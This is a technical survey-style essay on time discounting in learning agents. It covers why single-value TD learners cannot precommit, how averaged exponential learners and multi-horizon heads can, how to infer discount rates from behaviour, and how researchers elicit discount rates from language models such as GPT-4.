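Let V(SS) and V(LL) be the values of the two options at C, and let p be the probability that the agent takes SS. A temporal-difference learner's value for C settles at the average of what follows, weighted by how often the agent chooses it:

V(C) = p·V(SS) + (1 − p)·V(LL).

At N only LL is available, so V(N) = V(LL). Subtracting gives

V(C) − V(N) = p[V(SS) − V(LL)].

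As long as the agent sometimes takes SS, C is worth more than N on arrival exactly when SS is worth more than LL.

But the agent chooses 100 steps earlier, so it must discount both values over that wait. Let f(v) be the value at P of a state that will be worth v on arrival. If discounting preserves order, meaning that f(v₁) > f(v₂) whenever v₁ > v₂, the agent prefers C at P exactly when it prefers SS at C. It can therefore never prefer both SS at C and N at P, whatever the rewards and delays.

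Three of the models have an f of this kind because they keep a single value for each state:

- The average reward model subtracts the agent's average reward per step from the value at every step of delay. If a single reward R comes after d steps and each trial lasts d + 1 steps, that average is R/(d + 1), and the value at the start is R − dR/(d + 1) = R/(1 + d). This is a hyperbola in the total delay. But subtracting the same amount from two values cannot change their order.
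- Hyperbolically discounted temporal-difference learning, or HDTD, turns a value v into vR/(v + R) at each step, where R is the average reward per trial. Starting from R, this gives R/2, R/3 and so on, which is again a hyperbola. The formula rises with v, so it also preserves order.
- The semi-Markov model treats a whole delay of d steps as one long state and divides the value by 1 + kd. Dividing two values by the same number preserves their order too.

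The semi-Markov model divides LL's reward by 51 for the wait after N and by 101 for the wait before it, or by 5,151 in total, when the correct hyperbolic divisor for 150 steps is 151. It therefore values N at 0.0097 and C at 0.043, and goes to C. The average reward and HDTD formulas also go wrong here, since they give a hyperbola only when there is one reward to wait for. When the agent can choose between two rewards, the average matches neither.

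The simulations matched the proof. As Kurth-Nelson and Redish raised the reward for SS, each of the three models switched from N to C at exactly the point where it switched from LL to SS, so there was no range of SS rewards in which it would precommit.

### How an average of exponential learners escapes the proof

The fourth model is the 2009 agent described earlier, with 1,000 component learners whose discount factors are spread evenly between about 0.001 and 0.999. In this version, the agent acts on the average of the learners' values.

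No component reverses its preference, because each one discounts exponentially. At C, a component with discount factor γ compares 10γ with 50γ^50 and prefers SS if γ is below 0.2^(1/49), or about 0.968. So about 97% of the components favour going to C at P and choosing SS at C, while the other 3% favour N at P and LL at C.

The average still reverses because the wait reduces the impatient components' values much more than the patient ones'. The table shows each group's contribution to the average value of SS minus that of LL, calculated for infinitely many evenly spread components.

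| Components | Contribution at C | Contribution at P |
|---|---|---|
| γ below 0.968 (about 97%) | +4.50 | +0.001 |
| γ above 0.968 (about 3%) | −0.48 | −0.234 |
| Total | +4.02 | −0.233 |

The large impatient group determines the choice at C, but its values have shrunk almost to nothing at P, so the small patient group determines the choice there. Two states with the same average value can therefore lose different amounts over the same wait, which violates the proof's assumption. Whether a mixture of discount rates amounts to a set of competing drives is a separate question.

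The agent also needs accurate values for C. Every component learns from what the agent does there, so even the most patient component's estimate of C reflects the agent's usual choice of SS. This makes the agent sophisticated in the sense used earlier, although it has no model of the future, does no planning, and learns to avoid C by going there repeatedly.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish contrast this habitual kind of precommitment with a deliberate kind, in which an agent predicts its own lapse and acts to prevent it. The habitual kind should require experience of the outcomes, so it should not appear in a new situation, and distraction should not affect it. They wrote in their 2012 review that nobody yet knew how far precommitment in people depends on insight. To test a learner for habitual precommitment, a researcher must let it experience both branches many times before measuring its choice,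 because a single offer in an unfamiliar setting tests for planning instead.

### When the learner precommits

The delay between P and the next state has a large effect. The table below shows values calculated directly from the rewards above with k = 1. The last column shows the most reward the agent would give up at P to enter N.

| Steps from P to C or N | Value of N | Value of C | Ratio of N to C | Highest price for N |
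|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 4.341 | 0.23 | none |
| 10 | 0.820 | 0.831 | 0.99 | none |
| 40 | 0.549 | 0.289 | 1.90 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.331 | 0.136 | 2.43 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 2.95 | 0.03 |

The agent's choice at C is the same in every row. Its relative preference for N rises with the delay and levels off at about 3 to 1, which fits the pigeons' greater readiness to commit at long delays. The amount of reward it would give up to commit instead peaks, here at around 40 steps, and then falls, as in the earlier example. A researcher who measures that amount should offer the commitment neither too early nor too late, while one who counts how often the agent commits can offer it as early as the learner can learn from.

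Impatience can make precommitment either more or less likely. The calculation gives a minimum delay of 11.25 − 1/k steps before N becomes the better option. An agent with k below 4/45 already prefers LL at C and needs no delay. For k = 1 the minimum is 10.25 steps, and it approaches 11.25 as k grows. The strength of the preference follows a more complicated pattern:

| Steps from P to C or N | N to C, k = 0.1 | N to C, k = 1 | N to C, k = 10 |
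|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 2.73 |

A larger k makes SS more attractive at C, which makes N less attractive when the delay is short. It also flattens the far end of the discount curve, so when both rewards are far off, SS and LL are discounted almost equally and the agent prefers the larger one. The most impatient agents can therefore be the most willing to commit. Willingness to precommit cannot measure patience, and researchers need a separate estimate of k to interpret it.

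The comparison changes again if the reward for SS is adjusted so that the agents are equally tempted at C, each preferring SS to LL by 5.1 to 1. An agent with k = 10 then needs only about 5 steps of delay before it prefers N, while one with k = 0.1 needs about 694. A slow discounter strongly prefers SS only when the two rewards are similar in size, and extra delay then does little to separate them.

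This is an instance of a more general effect of the reward ratio. Kurth-Nelson and Redish varied the size and delay of SS together, keeping its value at C constant, and found that a smaller and more immediate SS always favoured precommitment. For example, a reward of 40 after 7 steps is worth 40/8 = 5 at C, the same as 10 after 1 step. At P, 100 steps earlier, it is worth 40/108 = 0.370, more than LL's 0.331, so the agent now prefers C even though SS is just as tempting there as before. In 2010, Kurth-Nelson and Redish knew of no behavioural tests of these predictions about k and the reward ratio.

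Precommitment is also very sensitive to the tail of the discount curve. In another simulation with k = 5, an agent with 1,000 components precommitted and one with 100 did not, although their discount curves looked almost the same. The most patient of the 100 components had a γ of 0.99, and raising it to 0.999 restored precommitment. That component had little influence over short delays, when many others contributed to the average, but over long delays it accounted for far more than one-hundredth of the average.

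Two agents that appear equally impatient in ordinary choices may thus differ in whether they precommit. Learners like these can precommit only if at least one component prefers LL, since an average of components that all prefer C cannot prefer N. Deep agents may not meet this condition, because their builders usually cap γ for stability. If LL is five times as large as SS and the cap is 0.99, no component prefers LL when LL comes more than 160 steps after SS. The agent will then never precommit in that task, even if its intended discount curve is a hyperbola that implies it should.

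### What each value head assumes about the next action

The multi-horizon network described earlier resembles the 1,000-component model, with value heads in place of the components, so one might expect it to precommit too. Its ability to do so depends on which action each head's update assumes the agent will take in the next state.

Under one rule, each head assumes its own best action. The head with discount factor γᵢ corrects its estimate toward

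r + γᵢ max Qᵢ(s′, a), with the maximum taken over the actions a.

Under the other, each head evaluates the action that the whole agent would take:

r + γᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest weighted sum Σ wⱼQⱼ(s′, a).

What follows is a derivation from these two rules and not an experimental result.

Under the own-action rule, head i values arriving at C at max[Qᵢ(C, SS), Qᵢ(C, LL)]. This is at least Qᵢ(C, LL), the value it assigns to N. Multiplying both values by γᵢ^100 preserves their order, so at P every head values C at least as highly as N, and so does any weighted sum of the heads with non-negative weights. The agent therefore never strictly prefers N, however strongly its preferences reverse, and it strictly prefers C if any head with positive weight prefers SS.

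In the worked example, with heads closely and evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the own-action rule values C at 0.3322 and N at 0.3311. The figure for C mixes the value of SS from some heads with the value of LL from others, which is the problem with standard Q-learning noted earlier. The agent goes to C and takes SS, which was worth only 0.098 from P. A naive agent makes a similar mistake, but it would value C at 0.3311, the value of its best single plan.

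Under the whole-agent rule, every head's value for C assumes that the agent will choose SS there, because SS has the higher weighted sum (5 against 0.98). At P, C is worth 0.098 and N 0.331, so the agent goes to N and would give up as much as 0.233 units of reward to do so.

The two agents have the same discount factors, weights and reward function, so an observer who saw only their choices between SS and LL at C could not tell them apart. Their choices at P may not distinguish them either if N carries no penalty. Under the own-action rule, the value of C is only about 0.3% higher than that of N, so small errors in a trained network could easily change the choice to N. A small reward penalty for choosing N, such as 0.01, would distinguish the two agents much more reliably.

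The published algorithms differ on this point. Fedus and colleagues' proof needs one policy for all heads, but they say the heads learn by standard Q-learning, which uses the own-action rule, and they give no separate target for them. On the most natural reading, their hyperbolic agent therefore cannot strictly prefer to precommit.

*Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) states the own-action rule explicitly. Its agent mixes its heads only when it selects an action, giving more weight to patient heads in states where one action clearly stands out. The changing weights could cause additional reversals, because the agent may be more patient at P than at C. But they do not allow it to precommit, because at P the same weights apply to both options and every head still values C at least as highly as N.

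Samiei and colleagues' method is the better candidate for a deep agent that precommits, because their agent learns from the policy it follows, which is closer to the whole-agent rule. The agent's weights vary between states, so its choice at P would also depend on the weights it had learned there.

None of the three groups tested their agents on a task like P-C-N, with a separate option to restrict a later choice. The closest experimental evidence is the 2010 simulation, where the components learned from the agent's actual choices and the agent did precommit. A direct test would train two copies of one network that differ only in the update rule and compare how much each gives up for N.

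The word "precommitment" may cause some confusion. Moghimi and colleagues call the method of Fedus and colleagues a precommitment algorithm, but they appear to mean that it sticks to a plan made at the start, not that it removes its own future options.

Planning agents show the same contrast as the two update rules. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) places hyperbolic planners in a grid with several places to eat. The naive planner sets out on a route that passes a doughnut shop, without predicting that it will want to stop there once it is close. The sophisticated planner commits to not stopping by taking a longer route that avoids the shop.

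The whole-agent rule creates a circular dependence that the own-action rule avoids, because each head's values depend on what the agent will do, which in turn depends on the heads. Skalse and Abate prove that in some tasks with no fixed limit on length, every sophisticated policy must choose at random in at least one state. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action could not settle on such a policy, and its heads might keep changing during training. The P-C-N task avoids this problem because it ends after at most two decisions, so the values at C can settle before those at P.

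## Inferring a trained agent's discounting from its actions

The learners described so far had discount curves chosen by their builders. With most trained agents, a researcher can only observe their actions. Knowing the γ used in training is of limited help, because γ is part of the rule that adjusts the network during training. Only the policy, a mapping from observations to actions, remains afterwards, and different policies can do equally well under the same γ.

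If the nearest reward in every training maze was also the largest, an agent that maximises reward with γ = 0.99 and an agent that simply goes to the nearest reward would behave identically throughout training. In a new maze with 40 units three steps away and 100 units six steps away, the maximiser goes for the 100 units, which have a discounted value of 94, compared with 39 for the 40 units. The other agent takes the 40 units and looks extremely impatient, although it was also trained with γ = 0.99. An agent's time preference in new situations therefore has to be measured, because the γ used in training doesn't determine it.

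### The adjusting-delay procedure

The psychologist James Mazur introduced a standard way of doing this in the 1980s. It searches for pairs of delays at which an animal likes a small reward and a large one equally:

1. Fix a small reward A, a large reward B and a delay a for the small one. Choose a starting delay b for the large one.
2. Present each option alone once, so that the agent experiences both current delays.
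3. Offer a free choice between them twice. If the agent takes B both times, lengthen b. If it takes A both times, shorten b. Otherwise leave b alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until b settles. Its average from then on is the indifference delay.
5. Start again with a different a.

At the indifference delay, A·d(a) = B·d(b). Solving for b gives a straight line under both of the main discount functions:

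- Exponential: b = a + ln(B/A)/ln(1/γ).
- Hyperbolic: b = (B/A)·a + (B/A − 1)/k.

The exponential line always has a slope of 1, while the slope of the hyperbolic line is the ratio of the two rewards. For either line, the average of b − (slope × a) over all the points gives the intercept, which can then be solved for γ or k.

The indifference delays in this table are invented, for rewards of 40 and 100.

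| Delay to 40 units (a) | Indifference delay for 100 units (b) | Hyperbolic fit, k = 0.245 | Exponential fit, γ = 0.954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| 5 | 18 | 18.6 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 31 | 31.1 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 56 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

The hyperbolic fit has a root-mean-square error of about 0.5 steps, and the exponential fit has an error of about 11. A line fitted with a free slope has a slope of 2.47, close to the reward ratio of 2.5. One indifference point would not have been enough to distinguish the two models, since hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.21 and exponential discounting with γ = 0.88 fit the first row equally well. A researcher who assumed exponential discounting and used only the last row would get γ = 0.97 for the same agent.

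The delays to the small reward, a, should include a = 0. Suppose a quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 chooses between rewards in the ratio 4 to 1. It is indifferent when the large reward is delayed by about 6.6 steps if a = 0, and by about a + 13.2 steps if a > 0. Without the a = 0 point, the plot of indifference delay against a is a line with a slope of exactly 1, so the agent looks like an exponential discounter.

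*Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats* (Mazur and Biondi, 2009) varied both delays and amounts, offering one unit of food against two, one against three, and two against three. In both species, the slopes depended on the ratio of the amounts, as the hyperbolic rule predicts. The intercepts suggested that rats discount four or five times more slowly than pigeons. Kurth-Nelson and Redish ran a modified version of the procedure on their 2009 learner, and the slopes again matched the reward ratio, even though all of the learner's components discount exponentially. The procedure therefore measures how the whole agent discounts, which can differ in form from how its components discount.

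A stable indifference delay does not prove that the agent cares about delay. Cardinal, Daw and colleagues (2002), in *Local analysis of behaviour in the adjusting-delay task*, trained eight rats for 80 sessions on a choice between one pellet at once and two pellets later. The group's average delay looked fairly steady at 10 to 15 seconds, but the researchers found no clear evidence that current or recent delays affected the rats' choices. In their simulations, subjects that chose at random met Mazur's criteria for stability after 15 sessions on average, close to the 14 his pigeons had needed. Simulated subjects with a fixed bias toward the large reward settled at longer delays, so a preference for one lever could be mistaken for patience.

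The remedy is easier to apply to artificial agents. A researcher can freeze the network, offer many delays in random order, and plot how often the agent takes the large reward at each one. If the agent responds to delay, the curve falls as the delay grows and crosses 50% at the indifference delay; otherwise it stays flat.

A frozen policy can respond only to delays it can observe, such as a distance on a map or, for a language model, a date in a written question. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's agent had to learn the value of each option by experience, so their slopes describe the behaviour of a learning algorithm and do not show how a frozen policy would generalise to delays it had not encountered in training.

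The same logic applies to longer tasks that don't offer a pair of labelled options. Schultheis and colleagues use the moments when an agent switches actions. If the agent acts optimally, the old and new actions must be equally valuable at that moment, so the method finds the discount parameters that minimize the squared difference between their values. This requires knowing the rewards, and researchers studying someone else's agent often don't know them.

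### Inferring preferences and discounting together

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Most of them assume that the agent discounts exponentially and departs from its best action only through random noise. Under this assumption, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit would seem simply to prefer smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, drops the assumption.

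The simulated agents choose each action with probability proportional to exp(α × expected utility). A higher α makes the choices less noisy. The naive agent predicts its later choices using delays counted from now, while the sophisticated agent uses delays counted from the moment of the later choice.

The inference starts from a list of possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, value of k, noise level and type (consistent, naive or sophisticated). For each agent, the program calculates the probability of the observed actions, multiplies it by a prior probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. This estimates preferences and biases jointly and shows where either could explain the same actions.

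In the naive planner's route past the doughnut shop, a second, identical shop lay closer to the start. An agent that had wanted doughnuts all along would have gone there, so its path is a mistake whatever it prefers. Some invented distances show how much the path reveals. Let a doughnut be worth D on arrival and a café meal V. The nearer shop is 3 steps from the start and the café 6. After 3 steps toward the café, the agent is 1 step from the other shop and 3 from the café, and it turns into the shop. If it is naive and free of noise, two things must be true:

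- V/(1 + 6k) > D/(1 + 3k), because it set out for the café.
- D/(1 + k) > V/(1 + 3k), because it gave in.

V/D must lie between 1.75 and 2 if k = 1, and between 1.97 and 2.82 if k = 10. If k is 1/3 or less, no ratio satisfies both conditions, so this one walk rules out discounting that mild.

A sophisticated agent with k = 1 and V/D = 1.9 would foresee giving in. If the shortest safe route to the café took 7 steps, the meal would be worth 1.9D/8, or 0.24D, while the doughnut at the nearer shop would be worth D/4, or 0.25D. The agent would therefore go straight for the doughnut, and an observer who assumed consistent planning would conclude that it liked doughnuts better.

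In the study's own version of the naive path, the program inferred that the agent was either naive or very noisy. The sophisticated agent's detour was more ambiguous when the map also had a closed noodle shop, because the agent might have been avoiding temptation or might have preferred noodles and not known the shop was closed. In a third case, the agent went to the doughnut shop in two of three episodes. The program still gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the remaining episode as noise.

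Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people who already knew that the agent liked the café rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two routes. In the second, people who didn't know this wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and preferences more often than time inconsistency, and the program ranked its top three explanations the same way. In the third, 50 people saw the three episodes, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café.

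The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. More importantly, agreement with people shows that the program's inferences are intuitive, but people could make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues ask for a different standard, which the learners with known discount curves described earlier could provide.

### What unlimited observation leaves open

More data will not always identify an agent's preferences, because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work on inferring preferences in economics and machine learning, and describes this as a central problem in both fields. Skalse and Abate determine how ambiguous the reward function remains when discounting is not exponential.

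Their formal definitions of naive, sophisticated and resolute agents show why all three act alike under exponential discounting. Suppose n steps have passed and a plan would bring reward r(t) after t more steps. A resolute agent values the plan at the sum of d(t + n)·r(t), while naive and sophisticated agents use the sum of d(t)·r(t). When d is exponential, d(t + n) is γ^n·γ^t, so the resolute agent's value for every plan is γ^n times the value the other two give it, and all three prefer the same plan. An exponential discounter's actions therefore can't show which of the three it is.

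For their main results, Skalse and Abate assume a best case in which the observer knows the environment, the discount function, the type of agent and the exact probability of each action in each state. These probabilities depend only on the differences between action values, so any two reward functions that give the same differences in every state produce the same behaviour.

The table shows three agents choosing between SS immediately and LL three steps later.

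| Agent | Reward for SS, LL | Value at the choice | Value ten steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 40, 100 | 40, 25 | 3.6, 7.1 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 20, 20 | 20, 5 | 1.8, 1.4 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 40, 34.3 | 40, 25 | 13.9, 8.7 |

When choosing, each agent values SS at 15 more than LL, so with equal noise they choose SS equally often. The rewards of the first two agents follow the construction in Skalse and Abate's proof, which changes the immediate reward by x and the delayed one by x/d(t). Here x is −20 and d(3) is 1/4, so the second agent's reward is 20 lower than the first's for SS and 80 lower for LL. A patient assistant with γ = 0.9 should choose LL if it acts on the first agent's rewards, because LL is then worth 72.9 and SS 40, but it should choose SS if it acts on the second agent's. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs of rewards exist in nearly every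 task of bounded length, as long as the two discount functions put different weights on a reward one step away.

The first and third agents differ in both reward and discounting. Offering the choice ten steps earlier distinguishes them, because the hyperbolic agent then prefers LL and the exponential one still prefers SS. This test works only if each reward is worth the same to the agent wherever and whenever it appears. An observer who lets rewards vary freely from state to state can always explain a reversal as a change in what the agent values.

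Even with stable rewards, the adjusting-delay procedure cannot recover γ unless the researcher knows how much the agent values each reward. An exponential agent with γ = 0.95 that values B 2.5 times as much as A is indifferent between A at delay a and B at delay b when b = a + 17.9. An agent with γ = 0.9025 that values B 6.25 times as much as A has the same indifference line. The two agents make the same choices between A and B at every pair of delays, although the second discounts twice as fast. This ambiguity could easily arise with a trained network, which need not value 100 units 2.5 times as much as 40. Gambles would distinguish the two agents if both maximise expected value. The first should be indifferent between A for certain and a 40% chance of B, and the second between A for certain and a 16% chance of B.

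Observing several agents can also help. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study agents that share one reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. The paper shows that, for a common type of noisy policy, if the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward function fits or only one does, up to a constant, and it may be wrong. In experiments with more than two agents, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit. A researcher could try this by training copies of a network with different values of γ, though the copies might not learn to value the same things.

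Whether an agent foresees its own reversals is a separate unknown, and the choice of task matters most for inferring it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) describes a job whose cost rises with each day of delay, for an agent that multiplies any immediate cost by a fixed factor. The table shows the day on which each agent does the job if that factor is 2 and the job costs 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. The last row follows from the definition of a resolute agent and is not from the paper.

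| Agent | Deadline Friday | Deadline Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Thursday | Thursday |
| Naive | Friday | Saturday |
| Sophisticated | Friday | Thursday |
| Resolute | Friday | Friday |

With the Friday deadline, all three biased agents compare a perceived disutility of 2 today with 1.5 tomorrow, and wait. With the Saturday deadline, the sophisticated agent predicts that it would put the job off again on Friday, so it compares 2 with 2.25 and starts at once, as an unbiased agent would. The two tasks together distinguish all four agents, though neither does alone.

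### Other causes of apparent impatience

An agent may also take SS for reasons other than time preference, the most obvious being risk. If each training step had a 5% chance of ending the episode, an agent trained with γ = 0.99 should discount a reward by a factor of 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, per step of delay. Removing the risk from the test won't help, because a frozen policy will still act as if the risk were there. A better control is to train matched copies with and without random endings and compare their indifference delays. Time limits need the same control, because a reward that would come after the cutoff is worth nothing.

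A limited planning depth produces a different pattern. Skalse and Abate represent it as a discount function that is 1 up to some number of steps and 0 beyond. With a limit of 10 steps, an agent that is 8 steps from SS and 11 from LL heads for SS. One step later LL comes within range, and the agent switches to it. A hyperbolic discounter switches from LL to SS instead, so the direction of the switch helps distinguish the two. If the agent uses an explicit search, the researcher can deepen it and check whether the agent still prefers SS. If the agent has no explicit search, the researcher can replace a long walk to LL with a single action followed by an automatic wait of the same length. This should make the agent look more patient if its foresight runs out after a certain number of decisions, but not if it discounts time.

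Value estimates are also less reliable over long horizons. Rawat and Rust show that if a network's estimates violate the Bellman equation by at most e, they can be wrong by as much as e/(1 − γ). For e = 0.1, that is 1 unit when γ = 0.9 and 100 units when γ = 0.999. These errors shift the indifference delay if they affect LL more than SS, but not if they raise or lower every option equally. To check for a shift, the researcher can force the agent down each route many times and compare the discounted rewards it collects with the network's estimates. If only the policy is visible, the researcher can instead repeat the measurement after more training. If the indifference delay keeps moving while γ stays fixed, the estimates probably have not settled.

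Random exploration makes long routes look worse than short ones. If an agent makes a random move on 5% of steps and any wrong move loses the reward, it completes a 5-step route 77% of the time and a 50-step route only 8% of the time. A learner whose values reflect its own mistakes will therefore learn to avoid the long route. Kurth-Nelson and Redish counted choices only after 200 trials, when their exploration schedule had cut the rate of random choice to about 0.004%. Switching exploration off at the test removes the random moves, but the learned avoidance of long routes remains, so the researcher should also lower the rate during training and let the values adjust.

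The time between a reward and the next trial also affects an agent's choices. If a new trial begins as soon as the last one ends, an agent that doesn't discount may prefer 40 units every 10 steps to 100 units every 40, because it earns 4 units per step instead of 2.5. Experimenters usually prevent this by adding a wait after SS so that all trials last equally long, as Cardinal and colleagues did with their rats. This works only if the agent takes the wait into account. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* discusses evidence that animals underestimate the wait, and that signalling its length or giving a small reward at the end makes them discount less. A researcher can show an artificial agent a countdown during the wait and check whether the agent's indifference delay changes.

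## Eliciting discount rates from language models

A researcher can describe a delay to a language model without making it wait. Behavioural economists have long questioned people this way, and researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models. Each question can go into a fresh conversation, so earlier answers can't influence later ones. But the model never receives the money it chooses, whereas each participant in the study that introduced the Kirby questionnaire had a one-in-six chance of receiving a reward they had chosen.

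### The Kirby questionnaire

The psychologist Kris Kirby and two colleagues published the questionnaire in 1999. It has 27 choices between a sum of money today and a larger sum 7 to 186 days later. Each choice has a value of k at which a hyperbolic discounter would be indifferent. If the smaller reward is A, the larger is B and the delay is D days, then A = B/(1 + kD) at that value, so k = (B/A − 1)/D. This gives 0.25 for $11 today or $30 in seven days, and 0.00016 for $54 today or $55 in 117 days. An agent takes the money today if its own k is higher than the choice's, and waits if it is lower.

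The items cover nine levels of k, with a small, a medium and a large reward at each level. The table shows the medium-reward item for each level and the yearly interest rate at which an exponential discounter would be indifferent.

| k per day | Today | Later | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 | $54 | $55 in 117 days | 6% |
| 0.00040 | $47 | $50 in 160 days | 15% |
| 0.0010 | $54 | $60 in 111 days | 41% |
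| 0.0025 | $49 | $60 in 89 days | 129% |
| 0.0060 | $40 | $55 in 62 days | 550% |
| 0.016 | $34 | $50 in 30 days | over 10,000% |
| 0.041 | $27 | $50 in 21 days | over 10,000% |
| 0.10 | $25 | $60 in 14 days | over 10,000% |
| 0.25 | $20 | $55 in 7 days | over 10,000% |

An agent's score is the k that correctly predicts the most answers. Suppose an agent takes the money today on all 12 items at the levels in the first four rows and waits on the other 15. Any k between 0.0025 and 0.0060 predicts all 27 answers, and the usual score is the geometric mean of those limits, about 0.0039. If the agent also takes $40 today over $55 in 62 days, the score stays the same but predicts only 26 of the 27 answers. An agent that always waits scores 0.00016, though its true k could be much lower, and one that never waits scores 0.25, though its true k could be much higher.

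A high rate of matching answers is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that flips a coin for every item will match its best-fitting k on about 60% of them. Because the questionnaire always lists today's sum first, a model that always picks the second option looks perfectly consistent and extremely patient. Consistent answers also don't show that discounting is hyperbolic. An exponential discounter with a rate of 100% a year would take today's money on the nine items with the lowest k and wait on the other 18, exactly as a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.0016 would. The questionnaire also can't detect a preference reversal, because SS is always available today.

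### Price lists and fitted choice models

A price list keeps the delay fixed and changes one of the amounts step by step to find where the agent switches from SS to LL. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, used a price list with very small steps. They told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The larger sum took 240 different values across the four delays. They asked each question 20 times, in a new order half the time, which gave 4,800 answers per model.

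The discount-rate score is the yearly interest rate that best reproduces the model's choices between $100 and a larger, later sum. A perfectly consistent model would take the $100 whenever the later sum was below some threshold and wait whenever it was above, so a graph of how often it waits at each amount would be a single step from 0 to 1. The reliability score is 1 minus the average distance between the model's actual graph and the closest such step. Suppose that for a one-year delay, with later sums from $101 to $120, a model never waits for $104 or less, waits half the time for $105 to $107, and always waits for $108 or more. It is off by 0.5 at three of the 20 amounts, so the average distance is 0.075 and the reliability is about 0.93. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5, so a reliability of 0.75 is only halfway between chance and perfect consistency.

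A version that needs fewer queries shows the model the whole list and asks where it would switch. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, used this method with 12 models and a list of eight rows, with sums of about 20 cents. The model had to reply with only the number of the first row where it would choose the later payment. This format makes every reply look consistent, because a single number cannot describe switching back and forth. The method would assign a discount factor even to a model that tends to answer "4" whatever the list contains.

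Other researchers fit a random-utility model, which assumes that the agent usually picks the option it values more but sometimes makes a mistake. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, used one with two parameters, a yearly discount rate δ and a noise level μ. A reward r that comes in d months has the value r/(1 + δ)^(d/12). If S and L are the values of the sooner and later rewards, the probability of choosing the later one is

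L^(1/μ) / (S^(1/μ) + L^(1/μ)).

For example, suppose the options are 1,000 in one month and 2,000 a year after that. With δ = 2, or 200% a year, the later reward is worth two-thirds as much as the sooner one. The agent chooses the later reward 31% of the time if μ = 0.5 and 2% of the time if μ = 0.1. The fit estimates both parameters from many such choices, so occasional odd answers increase μ without necessarily changing δ much. The fit also produces a δ for an agent that doesn't discount in this way, so the researcher has to check for that separately.

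For language models, the random-utility model can be exact. When a model has to answer with one letter, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next word or symbol. It then picks one with probability proportional to exp(logit/temperature), where temperature is a setting that controls randomness. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is the choice rule of a standard random-utility model, with the logits as utilities. If the network's weights are public, a researcher can read the logits directly instead of sampling hundreds of answers. They used the method to measure attitudes to risk, but it would work equally well for delay.

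Comparing logits also gives a simple way to remove the effect of option order. Suppose the logit for the larger, later reward (LL) is 1.2 higher than the logit for the smaller, sooner one (SS) when LL is listed first, and 0.4 lower when LL is listed second. The average gap, 0.4, is the preference for LL, and order shifts the gap by 0.8 in either direction. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0.4 means choosing LL 60% of the time. This method works only when the model answers immediately, because if it writes out its reasoning first, the final logits depend on the particular reasoning it wrote.

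The most flexible of these methods fits a surface to the choices. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied the delay d between the two rewards and the premium p, the percentage by which the later reward was larger. They fitted

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂p), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The agent is indifferent when p = −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂. An ordinary discounter has a negative b₁ and a positive b₂, so it requires a higher premium for a longer delay. With b₀ = −1, b₁ = −0.02 per day and b₂ = 0.1 per percentage point, the required premium is 16% for 30 days and 28% for 90. This pattern is a useful check because the fit doesn't force it. The surface fitted to Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reasons before answering, sloped the wrong way, with longer delays requiring less compensation. No positive discount rate describes such choices. The larger Qwen3-8B showed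 the expected slope but discounted only weakly over short delays.

### Estimates from 4% to 200% a year

In 2023, Goli and Singh tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt told the model to act as a survey participant paid in "tokens", an invented currency. The researchers also wrote the model's first reply, in which it agreed to take part. The model then chose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger amount 1 to 36 months after that. The larger amount implied a yearly interest rate between 5% and 200%. Nine delays, seven rates and 22 languages gave 1,386 questions, which GPT-3.5 answered 100 times each and GPT-4 ten times each.

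GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and raising the interest rate from 5% to 200% made almost no difference. Its choices depended on the amounts when both rewards came at the same time, so it seems to have chosen by timing first and used size only to break ties. Goli and Singh did not estimate a discount rate for it, because no standard discount function fits this behaviour.

GPT-4 responded to the interest rate, but it chose the later reward only 16% of the time. Its estimated discount rate was about 170% to 220% a year. The upper part of that range exceeds the highest interest rate offered, so the estimate depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve. When the choices were in English and used US dollars, the estimated rate was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in a set of human studies that Goli and Singh cite.

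Whether GPT-4 is less patient than people depends on which group it is compared with. If its 119% discount rate held over shorter delays, it would fall between k = 0.0010 and k = 0.0025 on the Kirby questionnaire. Kirby's comparison group, who did not use heroin, had an average k of about 0.013, so GPT-4 would look much more patient than they were.

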